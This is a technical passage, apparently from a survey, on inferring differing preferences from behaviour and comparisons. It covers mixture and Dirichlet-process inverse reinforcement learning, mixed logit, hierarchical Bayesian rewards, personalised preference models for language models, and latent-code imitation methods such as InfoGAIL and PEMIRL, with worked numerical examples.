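With a Dirichlet process, the inferred number of types still depends partly on the choice of $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is 1, the expected number of types before observing any behaviour is about 3.1 for 12 trajectories and 7.5 for 1,000. Strong evidence can outweigh this expectation, but short or noisy trajectories may not provide it.

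*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) combined the same idea with neural rewards. A shared network with five hidden layers turns the original features into new ones, and each type has its own linear reward on the new features. All the trajectories train the shared network, while only a type's own trajectories determine its linear reward. For each trajectory, the algorithm calculates the probability that the trajectory belongs to each existing type or to a new one, samples a type from these probabilities, and updates the rewards. It deletes any type that has no trajectories left.

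One of their tests extended Wulfmeier and colleagues' grid of red and blue cells. Each demonstrator assigned the values +5, 0 and −10, in some order, to three cases (four blue cells nearby, five, or any other number), giving six possible types. The adaptive method lost less value than Choi and Kim's method or the original expectation-maximisation, both of which used linear rewards. The difference was especially clear in grids where the true reward was not linear in the features.

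Bighashdel and colleagues also varied the true number of types from one to six. Fixing the model at two or five types hurt performance when that number was too low or too high, and the adaptive method was less sensitive to the true number. With three true types, values of $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1 worked best. Lower values produced fewer types and higher values more, and both increased the value lost. Surplus types were therefore not always as harmless as in the puddle grid.

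### When types behave alike

People with different goals often act the same way for part of a trip. For example, three drivers with different destinations may share a motorway until the first exit. This causes little trouble for a method that assigns whole trajectories to types. The shared stretch is about equally likely under all three types, so it barely affects the assignment, and the drivers' later turns show where they are going.

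It can be a problem for neural methods that reward a policy for making its type easy to recognise. In *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations*, Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman (2022) analyse methods whose reward includes the term

$$\lambda \log P(k|s,a),$$

where $P(k|s,a)$ is the estimated probability of type $k$ given the state and action, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of this term. If $n$ types share an action equally, the probability is $1/n$, and the policy loses $\lambda \log n$ of reward for imitating that action perfectly. With three types, the loss is about 1.1 times $\lambda$. Such a policy has a reason to leave the motorway even though every demonstrator stays on it.

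Bighashdel and colleagues' own method returns to expectation-maximisation and gives each type its own policy and discriminator. Another network estimates which type produced each recorded action, after training on the policies' own behaviour, where the type is known. They prove that, once the imitation is perfect, sharing an action between types no longer reduces its reward. In tests on simulated robots and driving, their method had its greatest advantage when the types overlapped most.

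### Fitting without a simulator

Most of these methods need to know how actions change the state, or must work out the best behaviour again for each reward they try. That is often impossible with records of real people. *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method that needs only the recorded trajectories.

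Their method first fits a policy that copies the demonstrator. If the demonstrator is already acting optimally, a small change to this policy should bring no gain. Suppose that leaning slightly more towards toll roads would save a driver three minutes for every extra pound spent. The driver doesn't do so, but doesn't lean the other way either, so a pound must matter as much to this driver as three minutes. In general, if $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\psi_i(\theta)$ for its expectation of feature $i$, the weights must satisfy

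$$\sum_i w_i \nabla_\theta \psi_i(\theta) = 0.$$

The method estimates these gradients from the recorded trajectories alone. The estimates are noisy, so it gives the more reliable ones more influence. It then calculates how likely the estimates would be under any candidate weights, and this likelihood replaces $P(\tau_i|w_k)$ in expectation-maximisation. The method groups demonstrators rather than individual trajectories, so its inputs must include who produced each trajectory, as well as the number of types.

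Ramponi and colleagues tested the new method on a continuous version of the puddle grid. One simulated demonstrator ignored the puddles. Three others avoided them: one always set off upwards, one always set off downwards and one chose at random. These three had the same reward, but grouping demonstrators by route could easily separate them. The new method grouped the demonstrators more accurately than the 2011 method, which required the researchers to divide the continuous actions into a few discrete ones. It was also faster, taking about 1.3 seconds with five trajectories per demonstrator, compared with 61 seconds for the 2011 method.

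The test also showed why grouping is worthwhile. The trajectories of the demonstrator who always went up were not enough to recover the correct weights until they were combined with those of the demonstrator who always went down.

The researchers then studied how 14 Twitter accounts chose which posts to share, setting the number of types to three. The four accounts in one type put a weight of 0.78 on a post's popularity, and all four were commercial (a bot, a company and two human-resources managers). The six accounts in another type put little weight on popularity and seemed reluctant to share often.

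These groups are plausible, but the accounts' true rewards were unknown. The data also didn't include which posts each user had seen, so the researchers assumed that a user had a 1% chance of seeing each available post.

Learning from records alone is also essential in education and medicine, where trying out a bad policy could harm people. In a 2026 dissertation, Islam used expectation-maximisation to group students by their rewards and fit a policy to each group. With only 53 demonstrations, this method was better than other methods of learning from demonstrations at predicting how students would choose to work on each problem. It also beat two policies trained by deep reinforcement learning. Islam applied the method to three healthcare datasets as well.

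In a classroom trial, students who used a policy learned from demonstrations scored higher on a later test than students who received no adaptive guidance. That policy came from the underlying single-policy method, without the grouping step, so the trial supports learning from students' demonstrations but doesn't test the benefit of dividing them into types. The better predictions from separate rewards also don't show that students would learn more if software used those rewards.

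### Goals that change within a trajectory

All of these mixtures assign each trajectory a single type, so they can't represent a student whose goal changes during a session. Islam's second method therefore divides each trajectory into coherent stretches and groups the stretches. It outperformed the other methods in the comparison, including some that also divided trajectories, on one education dataset and three clinical ones.

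A more direct approach is to give every step its own type. One way is to assume that the chance of switching types depends only on the current type. But a mouse may become more likely to give up on a goal the longer it has failed to reach it, and this model can't represent that. Another option is to include recent states in the definition of the current state, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A maze with 127 locations has 16,129 possible pairs of successive locations.

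Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory of earlier steps forward as it works through a trajectory. Their model is called PRISM. At step $t$, the network gives type $k$ a probability $g_t(k)$. The guessing step combines this with how well the type's policy $\pi_k$ explains the recorded action:

$$z_{tk} = \frac{g_t(k)\, \pi_k(a_t|s_t)}{\sum_j g_t(j)\, \pi_j(a_t|s_t)}.$$

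Refitting trains the network to predict these probabilities and fits each type's reward to all the steps, weighted by the same probabilities. Since the network's memory accounts for the history, the algorithm can calculate the probabilities for each step separately. Each policy plans as if its current goal would last forever, so the model can't represent someone who prepares for a goal they expect to have later.

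Sheng and colleagues first tested PRISM on a simulated grid where an agent heads for a goal but may give up after hitting barriers. Each barrier raises the chance of giving up by 15 percentage points, to a maximum of 90%. PRISM predicted new trajectories better than a model without memory and several single-reward models. It also recovered the value of each state most accurately for the agent that had given up, with an average error of 5.60 against 6.12 for the memoryless model. For the agent still heading for the goal, however, one of the single-reward models did better, with an error of 2.06 against PRISM's 2.40.

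The main test used recordings of 10 thirsty mice exploring a dark maze for seven hours. Water was available in one place, at most once every 90 seconds. With three types, PRISM found one that headed for the water, one that headed for the entrance and one that explored. Its average log-likelihood on test data was −0.65 per move, compared with −0.73 for an earlier switching model that includes recent locations in the state. These figures correspond to typical probabilities of 52% and 48% for the move the mouse made.

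The comparison may make PRISM look better than it is. In this test, the network's input at each step includes the action that the model then has to predict. The network can therefore choose a type that fits that action, and more types give it more options. This could help explain why the test log-likelihood kept rising with the number of types, from −0.87 with one type to −0.65 with three and −0.52 with six. It also makes test likelihood a less reliable way to choose the number of types. Sheng and colleagues chose three types partly because the maze had two obvious goals, water and home, and exploration accounted for much of the remaining behaviour.

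They also applied PRISM to recordings of people operating robot arms by remote control. They converted the camera images into 2,048 possible states and the arm movements into 32 possible actions. With four types, the model divided the recordings into segments of approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making small adjustments. The test log-likelihood again rose with the number of types, from −1.81 with two to −0.82 with six. However, with five or more types the segments became too short to interpret.

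The four robot types are stages of a task, and two operators with identical preferences would both go through them. A model that assigns types to steps can therefore find several rewards even when everyone in the population has the same preferences. To find differences between people, we would have to check whether some operators use certain types more than others do in the same situations, or switch between them for different reasons.

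## Individual weights around a shared structure

A mixture of types assumes that everyone in a group has the same preferences. But drivers may differ by degree. One might pay a little to save ten minutes and another might pay more, with no obvious place to divide them into groups. A model can give each person their own reward weights and still learn from everyone if it assumes something about what people have in common.

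### A distribution over weights

Economists have had a model of this kind since 1980. In mixed logit, each person's weights $w$ come from a population distribution $G$, and the person then chooses by the usual exponential formula. Since we can't see the weights, the predicted share of option $k$ is an average over all the weights a person might have:

$$P(k) = \int \frac{e^{w \cdot f_k}}{\sum_j e^{w \cdot f_j}}\, dG(w),$$

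where $f_k$ is the list of option $k$'s features. As McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, point out, a distribution that allows only a few lists of weights turns this into a model with a few types. With a bell curve, everyone is different. The integral rarely has a simple solution, so researchers usually draw many lists of weights at random and average the choice probabilities that they produce.

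If the data link each person's choices, the same weights must explain all of them, so the product goes inside the average:

$$P(k_1, \dots, k_T) = \int \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(k_t|w)\, dG(w).$$

In the earlier example of a town with a motorway and a coast road, drivers' preferences for the motorway might instead be spread evenly between −5 and +5 units of reward. Half of all trips would then use the motorway, and a driver who took it yesterday would have an 80% chance of taking it today. Two equally common types of driver, with preferences of −2.08 and +2.08, would produce the same two figures. They would also give nearly the right forecast for a toll worth 1 unit, which cuts the motorway's share to 40%. But for a toll worth 4 units, the two-type model predicts a share of 6.5%, when the true figure is 13.1%, because it leaves out the drivers with the strongest preferences for the motorway, who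 are the ones who keep paying.

Mixed logit can be used without knowing anyone's type. The first formula doesn't require information about who made which choice, and the second requires only information about which choices came from the same person.

### What many linear rewards can represent

This model can describe complex populations even though each person's reward is linear. McFadden and Train proved that mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random-utility model as closely as desired, given suitable features. A random-utility model is any model in which people choose the option with the highest utility, and utilities can vary between people and occasions in any way. The result's main conditions are that utility is a bounded, continuous function and that ties have zero probability.

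The proof starts from the fact that a polynomial can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range. Let $z$ be an option's attributes and $u$ a person's hidden traits. Each term of the polynomial is something that depends on $z$ times something that depends on $u$, so utility is approximately

$$U(z,u) \approx \sum_k a_k(u)\, x_k(z).$$

The reward is linear in the features $x_k$, with personal weights $a_k$. Adding a small Gumbel shock to each option gives the exponential formula.

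For example, suppose each driver has an ideal speed $u$ and loses reward with the square of the distance from it. The reward for driving at speed $z$ is

$$-(z-u)^2 = -z^2 + 2uz - u^2.$$

The last term is the same at every speed, so it doesn't affect any choice. The other terms give a weight of −1 to the square of speed and a personal weight of $2u$ to speed. Drivers with very different ideal speeds therefore all have rewards that are linear in the same two features.

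A model can therefore represent people who disagree even if each person's reward is linear. A pooled linear reward fails because it has only one set of weights for everyone or because its features are too poor. Giving each person a more complex reward function is only one way to make up for poor features.

McFadden and Train note that the theorem doesn't specify how many features are needed or which distribution of weights to use, and that the data may not determine these choices. But they cite simulations in which fairly simple distributions captured complex patterns of disagreement.

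In *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models*, Chang, Narita and Saito (2022) worked out when a given set of features lets the model approximate every random-utility population, including how its choices change when some options are removed. This is possible exactly when no option's features are a weighted average of the other options' features, where the weights add up to one and may be negative. In almost all cases, this means that the number of features must be at least the number of options minus one, so four options need at least three features.

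In the puddle example, if position is the only feature, the middle is halfway between left and right, so no walker can like it best or least. Giving every walker the same bonus or penalty for the middle would allow one of these tastes but not both. Adding the square of position gives the model two features for three options, so it can include both walkers who love puddles and walkers who hate them.

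Applied work often does not meet this condition. Chang and colleagues studied a dataset of fishing trips with four options but only two features, price and quality. Models using these features could not represent half of the 24 possible rankings of the options, and for some of those rankings the closest model's predictions were wrong by more than 70 percentage points. In these models, closing one option could raise another's share by at most 12 percentage points, whatever the distribution of weights.

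On a road network the condition can't hold in general, because there are far more routes than features. Even giving every road its own feature wouldn't be enough. In the earlier example of a trip over a river and a mountain range, each crossing has a toll road and a free road. The route with two tolls and the route with none together use the same four roads as the two routes with one toll each. A reward that adds up road by road therefore can't make both of the first two routes better than both of the others, so it can't represent a driver who prefers to pay at both crossings or at neither. This rules out some conceivable drivers, but it doesn't show whether many real drivers have such preferences.

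### Borrowing from other people

A population distribution also helps to estimate each individual's weights. Before seeing any of a person's trips, the best guess is that they resemble everyone else. Bayes' rule then combines this guess with the trips themselves:

$$p(w_i \,|\, \text{trips of } i) \propto g(w_i) \prod_{t} P(\tau_{it}|w_i),$$

where $g$ is the density of weights in the population and $\tau_{it}$ is person $i$'s $t$-th trip.

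If everything is normally distributed, the best estimate of a single weight is a compromise between the person's own data and the population average $m$:

$$\hat w_i = \frac{s^2\, w_i^{\text{own}} + v_i\, m}{s^2 + v_i}.$$

Here $w_i^{\text{own}}$ is the estimate from the person's own trips, $v_i$ is the variance of its error, and $s^2$ is the variance of the weight across people. Suppose the population average is 2, $s^2$ is 1, and a driver's own trips suggest a weight of 5, with an error variance of 9 divided by the number of trips. After 3 trips the best estimate is 2.75, and after 90 trips it is 4.7. If people hardly differed, $s^2$ would be close to zero and everyone would get nearly the pooled weight, whereas a very large $s^2$ would give each person nearly their own separate estimate. The data determine where the model falls between these extremes, because the drivers with many trips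 provide evidence of how much people vary.

Borrowing information from other people can mislead when the assumed distribution has the wrong shape. Half the walkers at the puddle have a weight of −3 and half have +3. A bell curve fitted to them peaks at 0, so it pulls the estimate for a walker with little data towards a weight that nobody has. A mixture of two types would do better. Borrowing also makes an unusual person look ordinary until enough data come in.

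Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, brought this approach to sequences of decisions. Their model gives demonstrator $m$ a reward $\rho_m$ and a level of consistency $c_m$, and makes the probability of each action proportional to

$$e^{c_m Q_m(s,a)},$$

where $Q_m$ is the action's long-run value under $\rho_m$ if the demonstrator acts optimally afterwards. Both $\rho_m$ and $c_m$ come from population distributions, and the algorithm has to learn those too.

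In many models, weak preferences and erratic choices look the same. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf partly avoid this by requiring each demonstrator's rewards to be positive and add up to one across the states. The rewards then describe only how much the demonstrator values each state relative to the others, and $c_m$ describes how reliably they act on those preferences.

Their simplest algorithm draws a candidate population, then draws a reward and a consistency for each demonstrator from it. It calculates how likely the recorded actions would be under this candidate, repeats this many times, and averages the results, giving more weight to candidates that make the actions more likely. This becomes very inefficient with long demonstrations, because hardly any random draws fit them well. Their second model drops the exponential formula and assumes only that demonstrators are probably close to optimal.

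They tested the first model on randomly generated decision problems, with one 50-step demonstration from each simulated demonstrator. A model with a single shared reward could find policies that scored higher on the demonstrators' own rewards than the demonstrators' behaviour did. The hierarchical model did clearly better still. Its advantage grew with the number of demonstrators, because each new one provided more information about the population, while the shared-reward model slowly got worse as it had to represent more rewards with a single one. However, the simulated demonstrators' rewards came from the kind of hierarchy that the model assumes, and the study didn't include any human behaviour.

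Each demonstration has its own reward, so the method needs no type labels. If someone provides several demonstrations, the data must link them before the model can use them together as evidence about one person.

### A common task with personal styles

Demonstrators often agree about the task and differ only in how they like to do it. All tennis players want to win the point, but some rush the net and others wait at the back of the court. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, split the reward accordingly:

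$$R_i(s,a) = R_0(s,a) + \alpha_i \tilde R_i(s,a).$$

The task reward $R_0$ is the same for everyone, $\tilde R_i$ is the extra reward for strategy $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is a preset number that controls how much the strategy matters. Each reward is a neural network, so no one has to list the features by hand.

Many splits give the same totals. One could set the task reward to zero and put everything into the strategies. The training objective discourages this with a penalty:

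$$\sum_i \Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{demos } i} \log D_i + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i} \log (1 - D_i) - \alpha_i\, \mathbb{E}\, \lVert \tilde R_i \rVert \,\Big], \qquad D_i = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i} + \pi_i(a|s)}.$$

The discriminator $D_i$ estimates the probability that an action came from a demonstration of strategy $i$ rather than from the policy $\pi_i$ that imitates it. The first two terms train it to estimate this probability accurately. The third penalizes the magnitude of the part of the reward that depends on the strategy.

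Suppose an action's reward is 3, 4 and 5 under three strategies, each with an $\alpha_i$ of 1. If the task reward is zero, the strategy parts add up to 12. If the task reward is 4, the strategy parts are −1, 0 and 1, and their absolute values add up to 2. The penalty therefore moves whatever the strategies share into the task reward, including any bad habit that every demonstrator has.

Distillation originally meant training one neural network to reproduce the outputs of another. Chen and colleagues first considered learning a complete reward network for each strategy and distilling what these networks had in common into a separate task network. But the penalty for differing from the task network pulls the strategy networks towards it before it has learned anything useful. Writing each reward as the sum of a shared task reward and a strategy-specific reward solves this problem, because every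 strategy's demonstrations then train the task network directly.

They tested the method on two simulated robots, with demonstrations from policies rewarded for performing the task in different ways. One robot balanced a pendulum using 20 strategies, such as leaning it slightly left or right, and the other moved forward by hopping or crawling. The learned task reward correlated with the true one at 0.998 for the pendulum and 0.943 for the moving robot. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which doesn't split the reward, achieved correlations of 0.51 and 0.89.

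The strategy rewards were harder to recover. Across the 20 pendulum strategies, the average correlation with the true strategy reward was 0.78, compared with 0.64 when the adversarial method learned from each strategy separately. The difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

In a further test, ten students guided a robot arm by hand to show it three table-tennis strokes: push, slice and topspin. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls. With topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90%. The task reward also gave lower scores to recordings that the researchers had altered so that the ball was never returned. These results are good evidence that the method can separate a goal from the ways of reaching it, but the students were told which strokes to play, so the strategies didn't reflect their own preferences.

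The method needs a strategy label for every trajectory. The researchers had these labels in the table-tennis test because they had assigned the strokes, but records of everyday behaviour seldom include them.

### Strategies as ingredients

Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, removed the need for labels. Their method, FLAIR, takes demonstrations one at a time and tries to match each with a blend of policies it has already learned. The blend's action is a weighted average of those policies' actions, $a = \sum_j w_j a_j$. FLAIR tries many random sets of weights and keeps the set whose blend visits states most similar to those in the demonstration. If the match is poor, FLAIR trains a new policy from scratch and adds it to the collection if that policy does better than the blend.

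Averaging actions works for a push stroke, which lies somewhere between topspin and slice. Averaging the actions of a walker who passes a puddle on the left and one who passes on the right would work badly, because the blended path would go through the puddle. FLAIR would detect this mistake, since the blend would not match any demonstration that avoided the puddle.

The blending weights also help train the strategy rewards. If a demonstration has a weight of 0.3 on topspin, FLAIR pushes the topspin reward toward making that demonstration 0.3 times as probable as the purest example of topspin. Under the exponential formula, the demonstration's total topspin reward should then be about 1.2 units lower than the purest example's.

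On three simulated control tasks with ten demonstrations each, FLAIR performed the tasks better than both the 2020 method and the ordinary adversarial one. The 2020 method did worse than the ordinary one on two of the three tasks, so splitting the reward doesn't always help. Finding a blend took 77% fewer practice runs than training a new policy with the ordinary method. Given 100 demonstrations that the researchers created from five basic policies, FLAIR kept 6 to 17 strategies, depending on the task.

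The table-tennis study came closer to measuring real preferences. FLAIR learned four strokes from one person, and 28 others then each gave only five demonstrations of whichever stroke they preferred. They watched the robot play and rated it on a questionnaire, without knowing the order of the policies. For matching their preferences, FLAIR's best blend of the first person's strokes scored 96.6 on average, and a policy trained from scratch on the participant's own demonstrations scored 90.0. The scores for task performance were 66.9 and 56.6.

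FLAIR depends on having varied demonstrations early on, because it can only represent a later one as a blend of what it has already seen or add it as something new, which takes much more training. DROID, a successor from the same research group, learns entirely from recorded data and separates shared from personal parts in the policies as well as the rewards.

### Agreeing on the objectives

People can also share several objectives and weigh them differently. Mixed logit starts with known features and infers the weights, whereas Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Diverse Experts*, start with demonstrators' known preferences and infer what the objectives reward. Their method, multi-objective inverse soft-Q learning, learns one reward per objective for each demonstrator and penalises differences between demonstrators' rewards. They call this agreement "reward consensus".

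Suppose the objectives are speed and comfort. Ana puts 80% of the weight on speed, and Ben puts 80% on comfort. If an action is worth 3.4 to Ana overall, it could score 4 for speed and 1 for comfort, or 3.4 for both, or many other combinations. If it is also worth 1.6 to Ben, only 4 for speed and 1 for comfort fits both totals. Someone who cares equally about the two objectives should then value the action at 2.5, although no one with those weights provided a demonstration. Ben's demonstrations help because his weights differ from Ana's. A second demonstrator with Ana's weights would not have ruled out any of the combinations.

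The method requires demonstrations labeled with the preferences behind them. Where labels are missing, another network predicts them from the trajectories. Yang and colleagues report that the method is competitive when labels are few and noisy, and comes close to the demonstrators' performance when every trajectory is labeled.

### Shared directions learned from comparisons

Much recent work on personal rewards learns from comparisons instead of demonstrations. Each person sees two options, such as two robot trajectories or two answers from a language model, and says which is better. Researchers usually model this choice with the same exponential formula, applied to two options.

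People can judge things they couldn't do themselves, so comparisons mix up skill and preference less than demonstrations do. But comparisons show only what people say about options someone else selected, and a method that works on them may not work on recorded behaviour.

A common approach gives person $u$ the reward $r_u = w_u \cdot \phi$. A neural network learns the list of basic rewards $\phi$ from everyone's comparisons, and only the short list of weights $w_u$ differs between people. The data must record which comparisons came from the same person.

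Sharing the basic rewards isn't always enough. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) compared several personalised methods on users with very diverse preferences. Averaged over known and new users, a single reward for everybody predicted 90.4% of choices, while four earlier personalised methods predicted 86.6% to 89.0%. One of the four predicted 94.4% of choices for known users but only 81.1% for new ones, whose weights it estimated from very little data.

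Their own method treats each person's preferences as uncertain and compares them with patterns learned from the whole population. The more comparisons a person has made, the more certain the estimate becomes, as with the Bayesian formula for drivers. The method predicted 95.3% of choices. On PRISM, a dataset of real people with an average of 5.7 conversations each, the improvement over a single reward was much smaller, from 60.1% to 61.8%.

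Errors can also come from how a model infers a person's weights from their comparisons. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proves that a simple one-layer transformer (a kind of neural network) makes wrong predictions for some people however many comparisons it is given, because it averages each person's answers and applies one fixed linear conversion to get the weights. Suppose every comparison offers one more unit of a single feature, and yes counts as 1 and no as −1. The average answer is 0.76 for someone with a weight of 2 and 0.96 for someone with a weight of 4, so a linear conversion that is correct for the first person gives the second a weight of about 2.5. The paper corrects the error by adding response times, which indicate how strong a preference is. In this example, a nonlinear conversion would also work.

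*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) presents P3L, a method that aims to learn differing preferences without knowing who made each comparison. P3L uses a neural network to turn each trajectory into a list of numbers. For each comparison, it subtracts the rejected trajectory's list from the preferred one's. It then uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences vary most. If half the crowd likes fast driving and half likes slow driving, the differences in speed average out to zero, so a linear reward fitted to the pooled comparisons would show no preference about speed. But the differences still vary widely, so principal component analysis finds speed as a direction.

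After a new user answers a few questions, P3L weights each direction and its opposite by how well each predicts the answers. Suppose one direction gives each answer a probability of 90%, its opposite gives 10%, and a second, irrelevant direction and its opposite both give 50%. The weights are then 0.45, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.25. The last two cancel out, which leaves a net weight of 0.40 on the first direction.

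Reversing someone's answer changes the sign of a difference but not its square, so when the crowd is evenly divided, the directions depend on how the trajectories vary and hardly at all on what anyone preferred. A feature that nobody cares about can produce a direction as prominent as the one for speed, and which directions matter has to be determined from the new user's answers.

When identities are available, P3L can also train its network to give similar lists to trajectories that the same person preferred. Kalra and colleagues compared the two versions in a simulated kitchen, where each artificial user wanted a robot to do one task, such as opening the microwave. The table shows how often the learned rewards predicted users' choices and how often a robot trained on those rewards did what the user wanted.

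| Tasks in the kitchen | Choices predicted: single reward | P3L with identities | P3L without | Robot's success: single reward | P3L with identities | P3L without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 90% | 27% | 83% | 33% |
| 3 | 53% | 84% | 83% | 18% | 80% | 24% |
| 4 | 55% | 78% | 72% | 0% | 66% | 5% |

With three tasks, the two versions of P3L predicted choices almost equally well, but the robot succeeded more than three times as often when the training data included identities. A reward can rank most pairs of recorded trajectories correctly and still produce bad behavior when a robot tries to maximize it. The version without identities came closer in a simpler test with a robot arm reaching for one of four targets, where it predicted 93.5% of choices and earned about 90% as much reward as the version with identities.

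## Neural models that infer a hidden code or group behaviour first

Many methods that give people individual weights need trajectories labelled by person or by strategy. Recordings of everyday behaviour often have neither label, so some neural methods infer a latent code from the behaviour itself. This code is a hidden variable that a policy or reward takes as input to represent the kind of demonstrator being modelled.

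### What adversarial imitation matches

Several of these methods build on generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a policy learns to fool a discriminator. The objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{demos}}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where $D(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the policy and not from a demonstrator, $H(\pi)$ is the policy's causal entropy and $\lambda$ sets how much entropy matters. If the discriminator is as good as possible, the first two terms measure the gap between the policy's occupancy measure and the demonstrators'. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives the same reading and names the measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the two are identical.

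Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, connected this to inverse reinforcement learning. They proved that if the reward can take any value for each state and action, fitting it and then finding its maximum-entropy policy reproduces the demonstrators' occupancy measure exactly. Exact matching isn't practical with limited data, because the policy would have to avoid every situation missing from the recordings. The discriminator provides a softer penalty for mismatches.

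A policy can match a population's behaviour perfectly and still lose each person's consistency. In the earlier example of a trip over a river and a mountain range, a policy that chooses at random at each crossing perfectly matches a population in which half the drivers always pay tolls and half never do.

In *InfoGAIL*, Li, Song and Ermon (2017) trained a policy in a racing simulator on recordings of a person overtaking another car, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The policy overtook on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which received one state and action at a time rather than a whole trajectory.

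### A code that the behaviour must reveal

InfoGAIL gives the policy an extra input, a code $c$. At the start of each simulated trajectory, the algorithm draws a code from a fixed distribution and keeps it until the end. The policy $\pi(a|s,c)$ can then behave differently under each code, but a policy that ignores its code can score just as well on the adversarial objective.

To prevent this, a second network $Q$ has to work out the code from the behaviour, and the policy earns a bonus when $Q$ succeeds. The bonus is a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the trajectory, which measures how much one reveals about the other:

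$$I(c;\tau) = H(c) + \mathbb{E}[\log P(c|\tau)] \;\ge\; H(c) + \mathbb{E}[\log Q(c|\tau)].$$

Here $H(c)$ is the entropy of the code and $P(c|\tau)$ is its true probability given the trajectory, which is hard to compute. Replacing $P$ with the network's estimate $Q$ can only lower the average, so raising the right-hand side raises a lower bound on the mutual information.

Suppose the toll-road drivers have two equally likely codes. If the policy ignores the code, $Q$ can do no better than assign each code a probability of 0.5, and the bonus is $0.69 + \log 0.5 = 0$. If drivers with one code always pay the toll and drivers with the other never do, $Q$ can identify the code with certainty, and the bonus is 0.69. Both policies match the recorded occupancy measure, so the bonus can favour the one in which each driver behaves consistently.

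It can also favour the wrong ones. Suppose drivers with one code pay only at the river and drivers with the other pay only at the mountains. Half the traffic still pays at each crossing, and $Q$ can still identify the code from any single choice, so this policy also earns 0.69. Yet no real driver pays exactly one toll. To save computation, Li and colleagues' version of $Q$ examines one state and action at a time, as the discriminator does, so neither network can detect the error. The problem disappears if the state includes whether the driver has already paid. In overtaking, the car's position supplies much of the relevant history.

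Li and colleagues tested the method on 80 recordings of overtaking and 80 of taking a bend in either the inside or the outside lane. With two codes, the policy learned to overtake on the left under one and on the right under the other. $Q$ assigned 81.9% of state-action pairs in the overtaking recordings to the correct side. A standard clustering algorithm got 55.4% right, and a neural network trained on labelled examples got 90.8%. For the bend, $Q$ classified almost every pair correctly.

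This test used recordings of real human driving, unlike most tests of latent codes. But Li and colleagues chose manoeuvres with two obvious versions and set the method to find two. The results show that a code can separate driving styles without labels, but they don't show that the styles reflect differences in what drivers want.

### What else a code can capture

The bonus rewards any difference that is easy to recognise. Suppose 10% of drivers avoid tolls, while half of all drivers keep to the left lane and half to the right. If the code has two equally common values, using it to represent the lane earns the full 0.69. Using it to represent tolls earns only about 0.07, because one value would cover only toll-payers and the other a mixture of 80% payers and 20% avoiders. The method would favour the lane, even if nobody cares about lanes and the avoiders care a great deal about tolls.

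Li and colleagues list expertise and habits alongside preferences as reasons demonstrations vary, and add that one person may not always act the same way in the same situation. A hidden code could reflect any of these.

In *Ess-InfoGAIL*, Fu, Tang and colleagues (2023) controlled what the code means by labelling between 0.5% and 2% of the demonstrations with the behaviour each one showed. Their version of $Q$ learns both to predict these labels and to recover the code from the policy's own behaviour, so each code comes to stand for a labelled category. A second, continuous code allows for variation in style within a category.

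The method also learns how common each code should be. It uses unlabelled demonstrations through an extra term that favours classifying each one confidently while matching the overall share of each code to its learned share.

Fu and colleagues measured success by normalised mutual information, a score for the agreement between two groupings $A$ and $B$. In its common form it is

$$\text{NMI}(A,B) = \frac{2\,I(A;B)}{H(A) + H(B)},$$

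which is 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. On Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm that reaches for one of six targets, the codes scored 0.66 with Ess-InfoGAIL and 0.30 with InfoGAIL. Across five tasks the averages were 0.79 and 0.57. Some behaviours were up to 100 times as common as others in the main Reacher test. Raising this ratio to 200 lowered Ess-InfoGAIL's score only to 0.63.

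Most of the improvement probably came from the labels. A version of InfoGAIL that learned the shares without labels also averaged 0.57, while Ess-InfoGAIL with fixed shares averaged 0.75.

Labels make the codes more reliable, but someone must already know the categories and have examples of each. Fu and colleagues had both because they trained a separate policy for each behaviour and used these policies as the demonstrators. Labelling recordings of people with categories such as "prefers scenic routes" would require much of the knowledge that the method is supposed to provide.

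### A reward inferred from one demonstration

InfoGAIL and Ess-InfoGAIL learn policies, and their discriminators are poor rewards. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) instead learns a reward that depends on the code. Its method, PEMIRL, has a reward $f(s,a,m)$, a policy $\pi(a|s,m)$ and an inference network $q(m|\tau)$ that infers the continuous code $m$ from one demonstration. If the reward were $m \cdot \phi(s,a)$, the code would be a list of the demonstrator's weights on the features $\phi$. PEMIRL's reward is a neural network, so the code can change it in more complicated ways.

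In each round of training, the inference network assigns codes to a batch of unlabelled demonstrations, and the policy acts under those codes. A discriminator built from the reward and the policy, as in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, then learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations, which trains $f$. A mutual-information term trains the inference network to recover the code from the policy's trajectories, and trains the reward so that the code is easier to recover from them. After training, the network can infer a code, and therefore a reward, from a single new demonstration.

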